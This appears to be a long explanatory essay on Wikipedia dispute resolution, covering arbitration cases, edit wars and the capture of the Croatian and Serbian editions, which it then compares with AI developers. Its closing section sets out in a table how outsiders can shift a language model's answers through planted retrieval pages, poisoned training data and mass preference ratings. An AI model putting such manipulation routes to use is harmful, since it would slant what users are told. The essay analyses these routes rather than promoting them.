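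Later research adds little direct confirmation that polarised teams are beneficial. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research, cites only one paper for this benefit. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) offers some support from interviews in which political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors was described as a strength.

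*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) points the other way on reverting. Wikipedia articles about wars that had higher revert rates tended to portray the enemy less strongly as an active party that makes its own decisions. Articles dominated by fewer editors also tended to have a larger gap between the two sides in this respect. These are correlations too, and one-sided articles may provoke more reverts. Still, they fit the idea that a broad mix of editors helps an article more than an edit war does.

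Stopping an edit war can also do harm. Administrators, who are editors with extra powers, can protect a page by restricting who may edit it. *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023) compared protected articles with similar unprotected ones. Protection helped high-quality articles, which kept their quality while the unprotected ones declined. But it hurt low-quality articles, since it may have shut out people who would have improved them.

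### How much slant does revision remove?

A better-written article may still favour one side. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They looked for 1,000 phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. They defined an article's slant as the direction its phrases lean, and its bias as how far they lean in either direction.

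Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats than *Britannica*'s and were more biased overall. Much of the difference came from length, since Wikipedia's articles were more than twice as long on average and had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, they were slightly less biased than *Britannica*'s.

Articles with more revisions were slightly less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a 0.01 fall in the bias score, while doubling the length was associated with a 0.02 rise. At those rates, an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to keep the same bias score. The average article had 1,924 revisions, which was not enough to remove its bias. According to Quartz's *Wikipedia’s not as biased as you might think*, the difference from *Britannica* disappeared only in the most-revised quarter of the articles.

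Greenstein and Zhu compared articles at one moment in 2012 rather than following them over time, so heavily revised articles may differ from the rest in ways other than revision. Research on change over time is mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which articles grew more moderate with more edits, as slanted text attracted opponents, the most biased editors left, and others toned down their contributions. But Wikipedia's article on its ideological bias describes an earlier study by Greenstein and Zhu that found revision had little effect. In that study, the average became more balanced mainly because newer articles leaned the opposite way from older ones.

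An article scores zero if it uses the two parties' favourite phrases equally, whatever its sources report, so a zero score is also not the same as neutrality in Wikipedia's sense.

### Disputes that nobody closes

When editors cannot agree, they can open a *request for comment*, which invites people from elsewhere on Wikipedia to discuss a specific question. A bot advertises the request for 30 days by default. Ideally, an experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then reads it all and writes a closing statement with the outcome.

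Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, published data on 7,316 of these requests from 2011 to 2017, and Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, describes what became of them. Of the 7,087 that the researchers could classify, 58% were formally closed and 9% ended informally, for example because the person who asked withdrew the question. The other 33% went stale. Some of those may have reached an agreement that nobody recorded, so the share of unresolved disputes could be lower.

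The requests did bring in outsiders; on average, more than half of the participants had never edited that talk page before. Finding someone to close the discussion was harder. Nearly 15,000 people took part in the requests, but only 759 closed any, and 57% of those closed just one. A formal closing came about 46 days after the request on average, and more than a third of that time passed between the last comment and the closing.

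The researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and read through stale discussions to find out what had gone wrong. Inexperienced editors had often asked vague or loaded questions. Some subjects interested too few experienced outsiders, and in other cases the original opponents argued so much that newcomers stayed away. An interested party that wants to keep the existing text could drive newcomers away just by arguing that much.

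Even a formal closing does not always last. A list maintained mostly by two editors has 80 closings that other people had asked to have reviewed. Reviewers upheld 40% of them, while 25% ended in a withdrawal, a reversal or a reopened discussion. The list covers only about 1% of the requests, and people had objected to these closings, so the failure rate among all closings is probably much lower.

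## What does the Arbitration Committee do about editors who will not stop?

A request for comment can settle an article's wording, but it cannot stop an editor who ignores the outcome. Administrators apply most of Wikipedia's limits and penalties for such editors, and the Arbitration Committee handles the hardest cases. Grisel (2023), in *Canceling Disputes*, traces the committee to 2003, when edit warring had become so intense that Jimmy Wales wanted somebody to take on the "difficult and painful and regrettable task" of banning people. The committee's fifteen elected members can remove anyone from Wikipedia, but they do not decide what an article says.

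### From a revert limit to a site ban

| Measure | Effect | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-revert rule | Nobody may make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours | A general rule for all editors |
| Page protection | Only certain editors can change a page | Administrators |
| Experience threshold | Only accounts with at least 500 edits over at least 30 days can edit a topic | The committee |
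| Topic ban | One editor must stay away from a subject | The committee, or administrators in designated topics |
| Site ban | One editor may not edit Wikipedia at all | The committee, or editors collectively |

Enforcing a revert limit doesn't require judging who is right, but the limit favours the larger side. Five people who agree can make fifteen reverts a day, while a lone opponent can make three. That helps any interested party with staff or followers, which is one reason Wikipedia also bans recruiting allies, the rule Larry Sanger broke. The experience threshold makes recruitment harder, since a new recruit needs a month and 500 edits before joining in. It also means that a newcomer with a valid correction has to ask someone else to make it.

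The committee has milder remedies too, such as a warning or an order that two editors leave each other alone. In areas it has designated contentious, administrators can restrict individual editors or pages on their own authority. Under the rules in Wikipedia's *Contentious topics/2021-22 review*, the committee will generally overturn those restrictions only on limited grounds.

A topic ban can be broad. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2011) describes one that indefinitely barred an editor from making any edit about Judaism or about Jewish people, history or culture, anywhere on Wikipedia. The committee can also reduce a sanction. In May 2025 it granted an appeal and replaced an editor's site ban with a topic ban on the Arab-Israeli conflict, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*.

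### How a case runs

Editors have to try other ways of settling a dispute first, such as talk pages and noticeboards, and a typical dispute goes on for months or years before it reaches the committee. Someone then files a request, and the arbitrators vote on whether to hear it. The editors involved submit statements and evidence, and anyone else can too. All of them can also suggest a decision on a "workshop" page.

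*Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, by the law professors Hoffman and Mehra (2009), describes a final decision as containing general principles, findings of fact about each editor's behaviour, remedies, and instructions for enforcing the remedies. The arbitrators vote separately on every finding and every remedy. They do not treat earlier cases as binding and follow few fixed rules of procedure or evidence. A prominent arbitrator told Grisel that the committee was nothing like a supreme court and "more like a field court martial".

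Hoffman and Mehra describe one dispute over whether Charles Darwin's Wikipedia biography should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809. Editors held two polls, asked for outside comments, requested mediation and finally went to arbitration, where they submitted over 30,000 words of evidence. The committee banned two editors from Wikipedia for a month for not cooperating with others, and barred one of them from articles about either man. It did not rule on whether the biography should mention the shared birthday, and everyone else was free to keep arguing about it.

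In January 2004, the volunteers who planned the committee quickly decided that it should not hear disputes about whether an article was true. One arbitrator, Mark Pellegrini, told Hoffman and Mehra that the committee's policy was to "sanction bad behavior, and let the community take care of the articles".

However, some misconduct can only be detected by reading the content. Suppose an editor writes that the gas heaters caused eleven fires and cites an investigators' report that gives the number as four. An arbitrator who knows nothing about heaters can compare the sentence with the report and see that the editor misrepresented it. Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee* article says the committee confirmed, in a case about the Holocaust in Poland, that it treats misrepresenting a source as a conduct issue. The committee would still not decide whether the other seven fires should count.

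### The Israel-Palestine case

In January 2025 the committee closed *Palestine-Israel articles 5*. JTA's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reported that the committee had already heard four cases on the subject since 2008. The disputes had intensified after the Israel-Hamas war began in late 2023. For example, editors fought over whether to call Israel's operations in Gaza a genocide and whether to apply terms such as "settler colonialism" to Israel.

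Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, reported on the evidence as it came in. One submission analysed twelve long discussions from the talk page of the article on Zionism and presented them as a small-scale example of the whole conflict. The committee took evidence until mid-December, aimed to decide by 11 January, and closed the case on 23 January.

The committee banned eight editors from the topic indefinitely for "disruptive behavior", which included non-neutral editing, edit warring and incivility. They can appeal after 12 months. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) gives their account names. Selfstudier, Nableezy, Nishidani, Levivich, Iskandar323 and Makeandtoss were on the pro-Palestinian side, and BilledMammal and AndreJustAndre were on the pro-Israel side. JTA's examples of the misconduct include closing a debate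 unilaterally to cement a change, insulting people and misrepresenting sources. Both outlets describe the group's misconduct without saying which editor did what.

The arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning AndreJustAndre from the whole site and gave him a suspended site ban instead (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). This meant that a new complaint within the next year could lead to a quick ban.

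The committee also created a *balanced editing restriction*, which caps the share of an editor's edits that can be about the conflict. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, an administrator who helped draft it, told Jewish Journal that once a third of a restricted editor's edits over the previous 30 days are about the conflict, the editor must stay off the topic until the share falls. An editor at the limit needs about two edits elsewhere for each further edit on the conflict. The cap applies to articles, drafts and their talk pages, and restricted editors may not touch the subject on any other kind of page.

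Administrators can impose this restriction without finding that an editor broke a rule or had a bad motive. That makes it useful against people who come to Wikipedia to promote one cause but behave politely. It would also restrict a historian who writes only about the region. An editor could satisfy it by correcting punctuation in articles about football. One arbitrator, Guerillero, predicted that it would be either "forgotten or a complete quagmire in 2 years", but thought it worth trying. The committee planned to review it after six months.

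JTA presented the 500-edit and 30-day threshold as another new measure. Kelly, speaking before the case closed, said it was already in force and thought it would help stop brand-new accounts from replacing the banned editors.

The committee rejected the proposal that came closest to deciding content, which would have kept words such as "massacre" and "genocide" out of the titles of articles about violence in the conflict unless editors had agreed on them. Kelly thought the proposal failed because it dictated exact words, but wanted some limit on repeated requests to rename articles. Kelly also doubted that the committee could avoid content decisions altogether. When an administrator blocks someone for adding disinformation, Kelly said, "I'm making a conduct decision, but I'm also making a content decision".

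Editors can impose limits of this kind themselves. They froze the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre", about an Israeli operation that freed four hostages, until at least August 2026, according to Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?*

Several pro-Israel critics told Jewish Journal that the ruling was too weak. One said far more than eight editors had treated the topic as a battleground. The anonymous editor behind a blog called The Wikipedia Flood thought the committee had banned the two pro-Israel editors only for the sake of "balance". The six-to-two split does not show which side behaved worse, because it also depends on how many active editors each side had and whom the complaints named. Another critic said pro-Israel editors were far fewer, so losing a few of them would matter more. If so, a ruling on conduct can change the content of articles by changing who is left to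 write them.

Kelly had not examined the merits of each ban but thought the conflict would never have calmed down with the same people involved. Kelly hoped experienced editors who had stayed away would now join. The committee later banned two more editors from the whole site for misconduct outside Wikipedia, as Jewish Journal reported in *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct*.

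### What predicts a sanction

Hoffman and Mehra collected the committee's 283 decisions from January 2005 to September 2007. They set aside 15, mostly cases that the committee had dismissed or the parties had settled. With the help of fourteen students, they recorded what misconduct the arbitrators found in each of the other 268 and how the arbitrators responded.

Antisocial behaviour, such as insults and harassment, came up in 65% of the cases. Edit warring and other failures to work towards consensus came up in 47%, and breaches of editing policies, including neutrality, in 42%. Impersonation, such as secretly running several accounts, came up in 28%. Defiance of earlier rulings and general chaos on an article were less common.

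The researchers used a regression to estimate how likely each remedy was, given the arbitrators' findings. A typical case had a 63% chance of ending in a caution or probation and a 16% chance of ending in a site ban. The chance of a site ban fell to 6% when the only finding was a breach of editing policies. It was about 21% with either antisocial behaviour or impersonation, and 38% with both. Bans from a whole subject were instead linked to breaches of editing policies, above all the neutrality policy.

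Hoffman and Mehra concluded that the committee tries to keep people who care about articles, even if they edit badly, and removes those who make life unpleasant for others or hide who they are. A company that slants an article politely, from a single account, would therefore be unlikely to get a site ban. But if it only cares about that one subject, a topic ban would be almost as severe.

These figures describe whole cases, which often involve several editors. One editor's insults and another editor's ban can appear in the same case, so the figures don't give an individual editor's chances of a ban. The study also takes the arbitrators' findings as given, so it shows that sanctions followed from the findings but not that the findings were fair. If arbitrators had been quicker to see misconduct in people they disliked, sanctions could have matched the findings just as closely.

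### Do well-connected editors get lighter sanctions?

Grisel, who studies law and society at Oxford, looked for this kind of favouritism. He went through all 524 cases the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and ranked the remedies by severity. To estimate how well connected each sanctioned editor was, he counted their edits to the pages where Wikipedians discuss rules and governance, and to those pages' talk pages. The median editor in a case had made 1,170 edits to the governance pages and 218 to their talk pages.

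Editors with high counts tended to receive lighter sanctions, such as an admonishment, while topic bans and site bans went more often to editors with low counts. The pattern appears only when Grisel excludes warnings, the lightest sanction, which also went to editors with low counts. He attributes this to established editors knowing the rules and seldom needing a warning. He also excludes administrators who lost their powers, because an administrator's job produces a high count.

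Grisel's counts are only a rough guide to an editor's connections. The governance pages include the committee's own case pages, so an editor who is often in trouble can have a higher count. The timing of the counts may be a bigger problem, because Grisel took them from XTools, a site with statistics on Wikipedia, and does not mention cutting them off at the date of each case. If they are lifetime totals, an editor banned from the site in 2006 stopped adding to theirs, while one who was admonished could keep editing for another fourteen years. That would produce some of the pattern even if the committee had treated everyone alike.

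Grisel accepts that the correlation between connections and lighter sanctions could arise either because the committee favours well-connected editors or because those editors break fewer rules. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare editors who had done similar things, which would require combining Grisel's counts with the kind of coding that Hoffman and Mehra did.

His main evidence for favouritism comes from interviews with 28 people who knew the committee from the inside or had dealt with it. One arbitrator said it gives longtime contributors "more leeway". A former arbitrator said the committee finds it very hard to resist if enough people push in one direction. Several editors who had lost cases said similar things. Those editors have a stake in believing they lost unfairly, so the arbitrators' admissions are stronger evidence.

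The interviews also suggest how connections might help. Supporters can submit statements at the start of a case, and eighteen otherwise uninvolved people did so in one case against an editor who ran automated editing software. Some praised his years of service, which had little to do with whether he had broken a rule. An editor the committee had sanctioned told Grisel that when ten people are in dispute with one, the easiest way to restore peace is to censure the one. Grisel concludes that the committee often aims to end a dispute rather than decide who is right.

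Grisel argues that established editors can turn a disagreement about facts into one about behaviour, where their experience gives them an advantage. A newcomer who loses patience may then be sanctioned for incivility or edit warring, even if their correction is right. This is a danger for someone like Timothy Messer-Kruse, who knew the Haymarket trial well but had few allies on Wikipedia.

The committee can ban even well-connected editors. According to Kelly, many of the editors in the Israel-Palestine case had a standing on Wikipedia that made it hard for any single administrator to act against them. The committee still banned them from the topic.

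### When the editor goes and the text stays

The conduct-only rule lets fifteen volunteers handle disputes about Gaza, homeopathy and Scientology without expertise in any of them. It also means that an interested party who won over the arbitrators could get opponents removed, but could not get an official version of the facts issued. And because being right does not excuse edit warring, editors on both sides have the same reason to stop.

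But a ban leaves the banned editor's text in place. In October 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published a report on this problem, *Damage Done* (2026). According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), which describes the report, six editors had been banned from the Israel-Palestine topic and three from the whole site, but nobody had systematically reviewed their work.

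The ADL is an interested party, though that doesn't make its findings wrong. It campaigns on the subject of these articles, and in June 2024 Wikipedia's editors rated it generally unreliable as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The ADL says several of the editors the committee banned in January 2025 took part in the discussions that led to this rating.

Israel National News reports that 91% of one banned editor's work survives on six prominent articles, including "Hamas" and "Zionism". This supports the claim that a ban does not clean up an article, but it does not show that the surviving text is biased, because much of any prolific editor's work is dates, references and other uncontroversial material. The figure would be more informative if compared with the survival rate for other editors of the same articles, which Israel National News does not report.

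The ADL also identified 19 accounts that it says are still slanting articles by subtler means. Eight were among the roughly 30 editors in its March 2025 report, *Editing for Hate*, and eleven were new. The ADL looked at 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited, and found that the new accounts had made the most recent edit on about six in ten. It treats the most recent edit as effectively the page's current text, but that edit may have changed only punctuation. The ADL also chose the articles because these accounts were active on them, which makes a high share less surprising.

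The earlier report made a rough comparison between the 30 editors and three other groups, including one that worked on US-China relations. It found the 30 far more active, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA. One would expect high activity from a coordinated campaign, but also from people who care a lot about a war.

The ADL's individual examples are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them in the articles' histories. According to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026), an editor removed about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war in November 2023, including forensic documentation of atrocities in the 7 October attacks. The ADL says the article now mentions these acts only briefly, as reported claims. If reliable sources state them as fact, that wording breaks Wikipedia's rules on attribution.

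In another example, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's human rights abuses into a separate article called "Criticism of Hamas". Johnson and colleagues warned researchers not to mistake such moves for concealment. A reviewer would need to check whether the main article kept a fair summary, since far fewer people read the separate one.

The ADL estimates that coordinated editing fell by about 95% after the 2025 report. It links the fall to scrutiny from Congress, federal authorities and Wikipedia, so the bans may explain only part of it. The arrival of new accounts fits the simulation by Iñiguez and colleagues, in which newcomers can prolong a conflict after earlier opponents have left.

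The Wikimedia Foundation responded to an earlier ADL report by saying that it "categorically" condemned antisemitism, according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle. That does not address the complaint that banned editors' text is still on the site. A better answer is that a sentence on Wikipedia should be judged by its sources, whoever wrote it. Deleting everything a banned editor had written would remove a lot of accurate material and give each side a strong reason to get its opponents banned. Any qualified editor can already correct what remains, but in this topic the experience threshold keeps most people out, and the quarrels have driven away some who qualify.

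An AI developer that blocks accounts for manipulating its preference feedback has the same problem. If the developer has already trained a model on their ratings, blocking the accounts does not undo the effect.

The ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to audit the banned editors' work, verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects and end anonymous editing. Identity checks might expose some conflicts of interest, but they would put volunteers at risk and would not correct existing text. An audit would address the text directly, but it would give the Foundation a say over content that it does not have now, and give governments and pressure groups one place to send their demands.

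As a more limited option, the committee could order a review whenever it bans someone for misrepresenting sources or for non-neutral editing. Editors with no part in the dispute would check the contested passages against the sources, and the committee would have no say in the result. It would be hard to find enough of these editors, since a third of requests for comment on the site already go stale.

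## How have organised groups taken over Wikipedia articles and editions?

The Arbitration Committee has power only over English Wikipedia. Other language editions write and enforce their own policies and choose their own administrators. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators who should have dealt with misconduct were themselves slanting the articles, and they stayed in control for about ten years.

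### A whole edition: Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators made Croatian Wikipedia present the Croatian far right's version of history. The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", whereas the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave known deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'. Due weight is meant to prevent this false balance.

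*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, a study by three University of Washington researchers, describes how the group took control of the edition. The edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Administrators can block other editors. Above them are *bureaucrats*, who can appoint or remove administrators, and *checkusers*, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and so catch someone running several. For a time, one leader of the group was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another leader ran private Discord and Telegram channels where members agreed on a position before presenting it in public. He also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated technical data to defend against accusations.

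Once sympathetic editors held those posts, the group could use the ordinary rules to punish critics. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias. Administrators repeatedly deleted another editor's additions on LGBT subjects for supposed faults in language or style. Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing one.

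The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia was public knowledge by September 2013, when critics started a Facebook page to expose the bias, a national newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told pupils to avoid the site. Other editors tried several times to take back control and failed, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The Wikimedia Foundation stepped in only after it was discovered that an administrator known as Kubura had used about eighty *sockpuppets*, extra accounts that pose as separate people, to manipulate discussions and elections. The Foundation banned him from all its projects in November 2020, and new people could then take up posts.

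Readers could see the slant for at least seven years, but the intervention came when someone proved that the group had cheated with accounts. A more disciplined group that won its elections honestly might have lasted longer. The damage has outlasted the group. One administrator elected since then is so busy keeping vandals out that they have little time to write the rules the edition still lacks.

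### Why the neighbouring editions held out

Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are largely the same language, and Wikipedia has separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions as well as an older Serbo-Croatian one that serves everybody. *Governance Capture* gives these figures for them, with monthly averages since 2016:

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Devices used to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
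| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

The researchers interviewed 15 people in 2022, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many languages. They think the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions escaped takeover mainly because they were not worth taking over. Both had fewer readers, and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia had no national audience to win over. One interviewee described it as a place for "outcasts" from the other three editions.

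That does not explain the Serbian edition, which was as attractive a target as the Croatian one. A founder told the researchers that its early leaders made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Infiltrators could have qualified just as easily, but the policy produced a large and politically mixed leadership before anyone tried to take over, so no faction controlled appointments. On Croatian Wikipedia, people got posts through personal connections with the leading group.

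Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules, including a procedure for removing administrators who abused their powers. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made it harder to pack an election with sockpuppets. Wikimedia Serbia, an active local organisation, brought outside attention to the edition, though it did not control the articles. The researchers conclude that the risk of takeover is highest when an attractive edition has both a closed leadership and few formal rules, and medium when it has only one of these weaknesses.

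This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on a comparison of two editions that also differed in other ways. Serbian has about 50% more native speakers than Croatian, so its Wikipedia had more potential editors to begin with. The takeover itself caused some of the gap in active editors, because hostility drove people away from the Croatian edition. The account of the Serbian edition's openness comes partly from someone who helped create that openness and who is also a main source for what went wrong in the Croatian edition.

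### The Serbian bans

On 30 March 2026, after years of complaints, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and very active editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all its projects. The Foundation's 2021 report on the Croatian takeover had warned that the Serbian edition was also vulnerable to nationalist bias. In 2024 the Serbian magazine *Vreme* described Serbian Wikipedia articles that played down Serbian war crimes, and in 2025 the magazine *Radar* found pro-government language in the edition's articles about Serbia's anti-corruption protests.

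The reported details of the Serbian case do not fit a takeover well, although it looks like a repeat of what happened on the Croatian edition and seems to weaken the idea that openness and rules had protected the Serbian one. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an experienced Serbian editor says that the six had no apparent connection with one another and did not seem to act as a political group. They included supporters of the government, opponents of it and people with little interest in politics.

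The Foundation published no reasons for the bans. Its policy describes a global ban as a last resort that follows a complaint, an investigation and approval by several staff members. A Wikimedia Serbia board member who is also an administrator of the edition told *Vreme* that neither he nor the organisation knew how the Foundation had reached its decision. Three other administrators gave up their powers soon afterwards. In April the edition had ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, so the bans may have left fewer people to protect it, although protecting it was their purpose.

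An anonymous user told *Vreme* that the bans were a huge success for freedom of knowledge. Editors who commented on the report objected to the secrecy, and one asked what there was to discuss "when the court gives us no rationale". Another urged patience because the Foundation had taken until the summer of 2021 to publish its report on the Croatian case. In that case, however, volunteers had been documenting the abuses in public since 2013, and hardly anyone needed the Foundation to explain why it had banned Kubura.

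Secrecy can protect people who complain about a nationalist administrator, since they may be in danger, and the contributors who helped with the report asked to stay anonymous for their safety. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation broke up a captured leadership, punished six unrelated offences, or acted on a misleading complaint from somebody's opponents. The practice has continued. The Signpost reported that on 2 November 2026 the Foundation banned an Italian contributor who apparently had no warning and learned of the ban when they could not log in.

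The Foundation said more about its reasons in September 2021, when it banned seven users from mainland China and removed administrator powers from twelve other people on its Chinese-language projects. Maggie Dennis, a vice president, said it had found security risks from the "infiltration" of its systems, including posts with access to personal information and elected bodies. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users* (2021) also mentions earlier reports of canvassing outside Wikipedia to get mainland administrators elected. As in Croatia, the aim was to control these posts rather than any one article.

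### A topic: the Holocaust in Poland

English Wikipedia is much harder to take over. Even at a record low in April 2026, it had 411 active administrators, who do not depend on one another for their positions. But most administrators never look at most subjects, and a handful of persistent editors can dominate a topic that few others know well.

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argue that for about a decade a group of committed editors used articles on the Holocaust in Poland to promote a version of events favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists. In this version, Poles were less antisemitic and did more to save Jews than historians have found, and most Jews supported Communism.

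Two university professors read dozens of Wikipedia articles, along with hundreds of talk pages, noticeboard discussions and arbitration cases, according to The Panther's *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia’s historical accounts*. The discussions and cases matter because readers can't tell from the articles alone why an error survived. Grabowski, one of the professors, told The Jewish Independent's *Wikipedia’s Holocaust entries distorted by Polish nationalists* that a small group of insiders had made it "practically impossible" to correct distortions in the Holocaust articles. He said hundreds of thousands of people read the articles each month.

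Nathan TeBlunthuis reviewed the study for The Signpost. He accepted its central finding, that English Wikipedia had been presenting systematically misleading information, and called this an important contribution. The accused editors disputed it. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), a web page by the Polish Council of Christians and Jews that repeats the accusation, links to replies by three of them: Piotr Konieczny's in the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*, another editor's on Substack, and Richard Tylman's, which the page carries at his request. Konieczny also helps write the research column in which TeBlunthuis's review appeared, which suggests how few people know both Wikipedia and the subject.

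Grabowski studies the Holocaust in Poland, so he has a stake in whose scholarship Wikipedia relies on. Anyone who reads Polish can check his account of what a source says, so his stake is no reason to doubt him on that. The paper's title also calls the distortion intentional, which matters a lot to the people accused but makes little difference to readers. Intent is harder to prove, because someone who sincerely believed the nationalist version would choose many of the same sources and defend them just as stubbornly.

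The Arbitration Committee opened a case without a request and ruled in May 2023. It banned two editors from the topic and allowed them to appeal after twelve months. It also asked the Wikimedia Foundation for a white paper on research ethics, and The Signpost later reported on a draft advising academics on how to avoid exposing the identities of the editors they study.

In this case the committee confirmed that it could punish editors for misrepresenting sources, but Klein thought it had failed to do so. In *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, a statement from her employer, Chapman University, she said the arbitrators had looked at things like uncivil language and had "done nothing about source misrepresentation". She said this sent the message that editors could falsify the past if they were nice about it. She also said the arbitrators had banned an editor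 who brought in trustworthy scholarship and let off one who had written blatantly antisemitic material.

Her complaint shows a gap in the conduct rule, because arbitrators will struggle to catch distortion when the source is a Polish book they cannot read. It is even harder to catch when each citation is accurate and the slant comes from the editor's choice of books. Klein wanted the committee to ask historians for help, as some editors had suggested. Historians would have supplied the missing expertise, but the committee would have had to choose them, and both sides would have fought over the choice because the dispute was about which historians to trust.

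### Single articles: paid editors and private groups

Taking over a single article requires fewer people than taking over a whole edition. In *Governance Capture*, a volunteer who led a project against climate change denial said that Wikipedia has very good defences against disinformation, but that they all need a lot of editors. Little-read articles on English Wikipedia don't have that many editors, and an article about a mid-sized company may have nobody watching it except the company.

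Some firms sell this kind of influence. In August 2015 volunteers on English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that one group had apparently been using to write promotional articles for undisclosed payment, and deleted 210 articles. The group looked for businesses and artists whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, offered to get the drafts published for a fee, and later charged some of these clients to protect the published articles. The volunteers examined a little over three months of edits, though the business had probably been running for longer. The group was exposed because hundreds of accounts were behaving alike. A public relations firm that carefully uses one account for each client leaves much less of a pattern.

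Campaigners have organised in private too. In 2008 the pro-Palestinian website Electronic Intifada published emails from a private mailing list that CAMERA, an American pro-Israel media monitoring group, was using to recruit people to edit articles about the conflict. One member advised recruits who wanted to become administrators to avoid Israel-related articles for a month and build goodwill with editors who could later vote for them. Wikipedia's administrators sanctioned five editors. On the other side, volunteers connected with Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian group of technology workers, coordinated their work on articles about the conflict through a Discord channel in 2024, until journalists drew attention to it that autumn.

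Planning edits together can be honest. Museums and universities teach groups of people to edit, and a group may be correcting real errors. It becomes a problem when members join a discussion as if they had arrived separately, because Wikipedia's editors treat agreement among independent people as evidence. If ten members of a mailing list support a change, the editor who closes the discussion may count their shared opinion as ten separate ones. The public record does not contain the emails, so in both of these cases outsiders had to reveal the connection.

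### Where one organisation decides

An interested party gains little by winning over Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and most famous editor. In November 2025 Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was carrying out a genocide. He proposed an opening that would say which kinds of bodies had made or rejected the claim. Wilmot (2026) recounts in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that editors who had spent a huge amount of time weighing the evidence were furious. One told him to argue his position like anyone else, since he "is just an editor". Wales has no special powers over the text, whereas a founder who still ran an AI company could probably have had its chatbot's answer changed within days.

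In that respect, the developer resembles Croatian Wikipedia more than English Wikipedia. A few people make the decisions, they or their managers choose who joins them, and outsiders cannot overrule them. If three employees handle complaints about product safety, the heater company from the earlier example has to convince only those three, or the manager who writes their instructions. The employees may also have to rely on the company's account of the evidence, much as arbitrators who could not read Polish had to rely on the editors involved in the case.

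A developer has some protection that volunteers lack. It knows who its employees are, so nobody can pack the review team with eighty fake accounts, and it can pay a specialist to read the documents. But it has no sister editions. Critics of the Jasenovac article could compare it with the English and German ones, and the Foundation had the authority to remove Kubura. Comparing answers from rival chatbots is a weaker check, because the models are trained on much of the same text and can repeat its errors.

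A single decision-maker also has trouble proving that nobody has captured it. The Foundation may have had good reasons for its Serbian bans, but Serbian editors can only take its word for that. If a developer corrects the number of fires in its chatbot's answers without publishing who asked for the change or what evidence it relied on, the campaigners have to take its word too, even if four is the right number.

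## How much can outsiders change what a model says?

People with no contacts at the company that develops a language model can influence what it says through retrieval, training data and preference feedback. These methods differ in how much work they take, how many people see the result and how long it lasts.

| Route | What the outsider has to do | Whose answers change | How long the change lasts |
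|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Publish a page that the chatbot's search finds | Anyone whose question leads to that page, on any chatbot that searches the web | Until the page disappears, the developer blocks it or better pages replace it |
| Training data | Publish material before the developer collects it, and get it past the filters | Potentially everyone who uses the model, even with web search off | Until further training wears it down or a new model replaces the old one |
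| Preference feedback | Rate enough answers, on a service that trains on ratings | Everyone who uses the updated model | Until the developer withdraws the update or trains against it |

Researchers know most about retrieval because anyone can question a commercial chatbot and read its answers. Researchers can't insert documents into ChatGPT's training data, so they run most experiments on the other two routes with smaller models they can train themselves.

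### The Pravda network: 33% or 5%?

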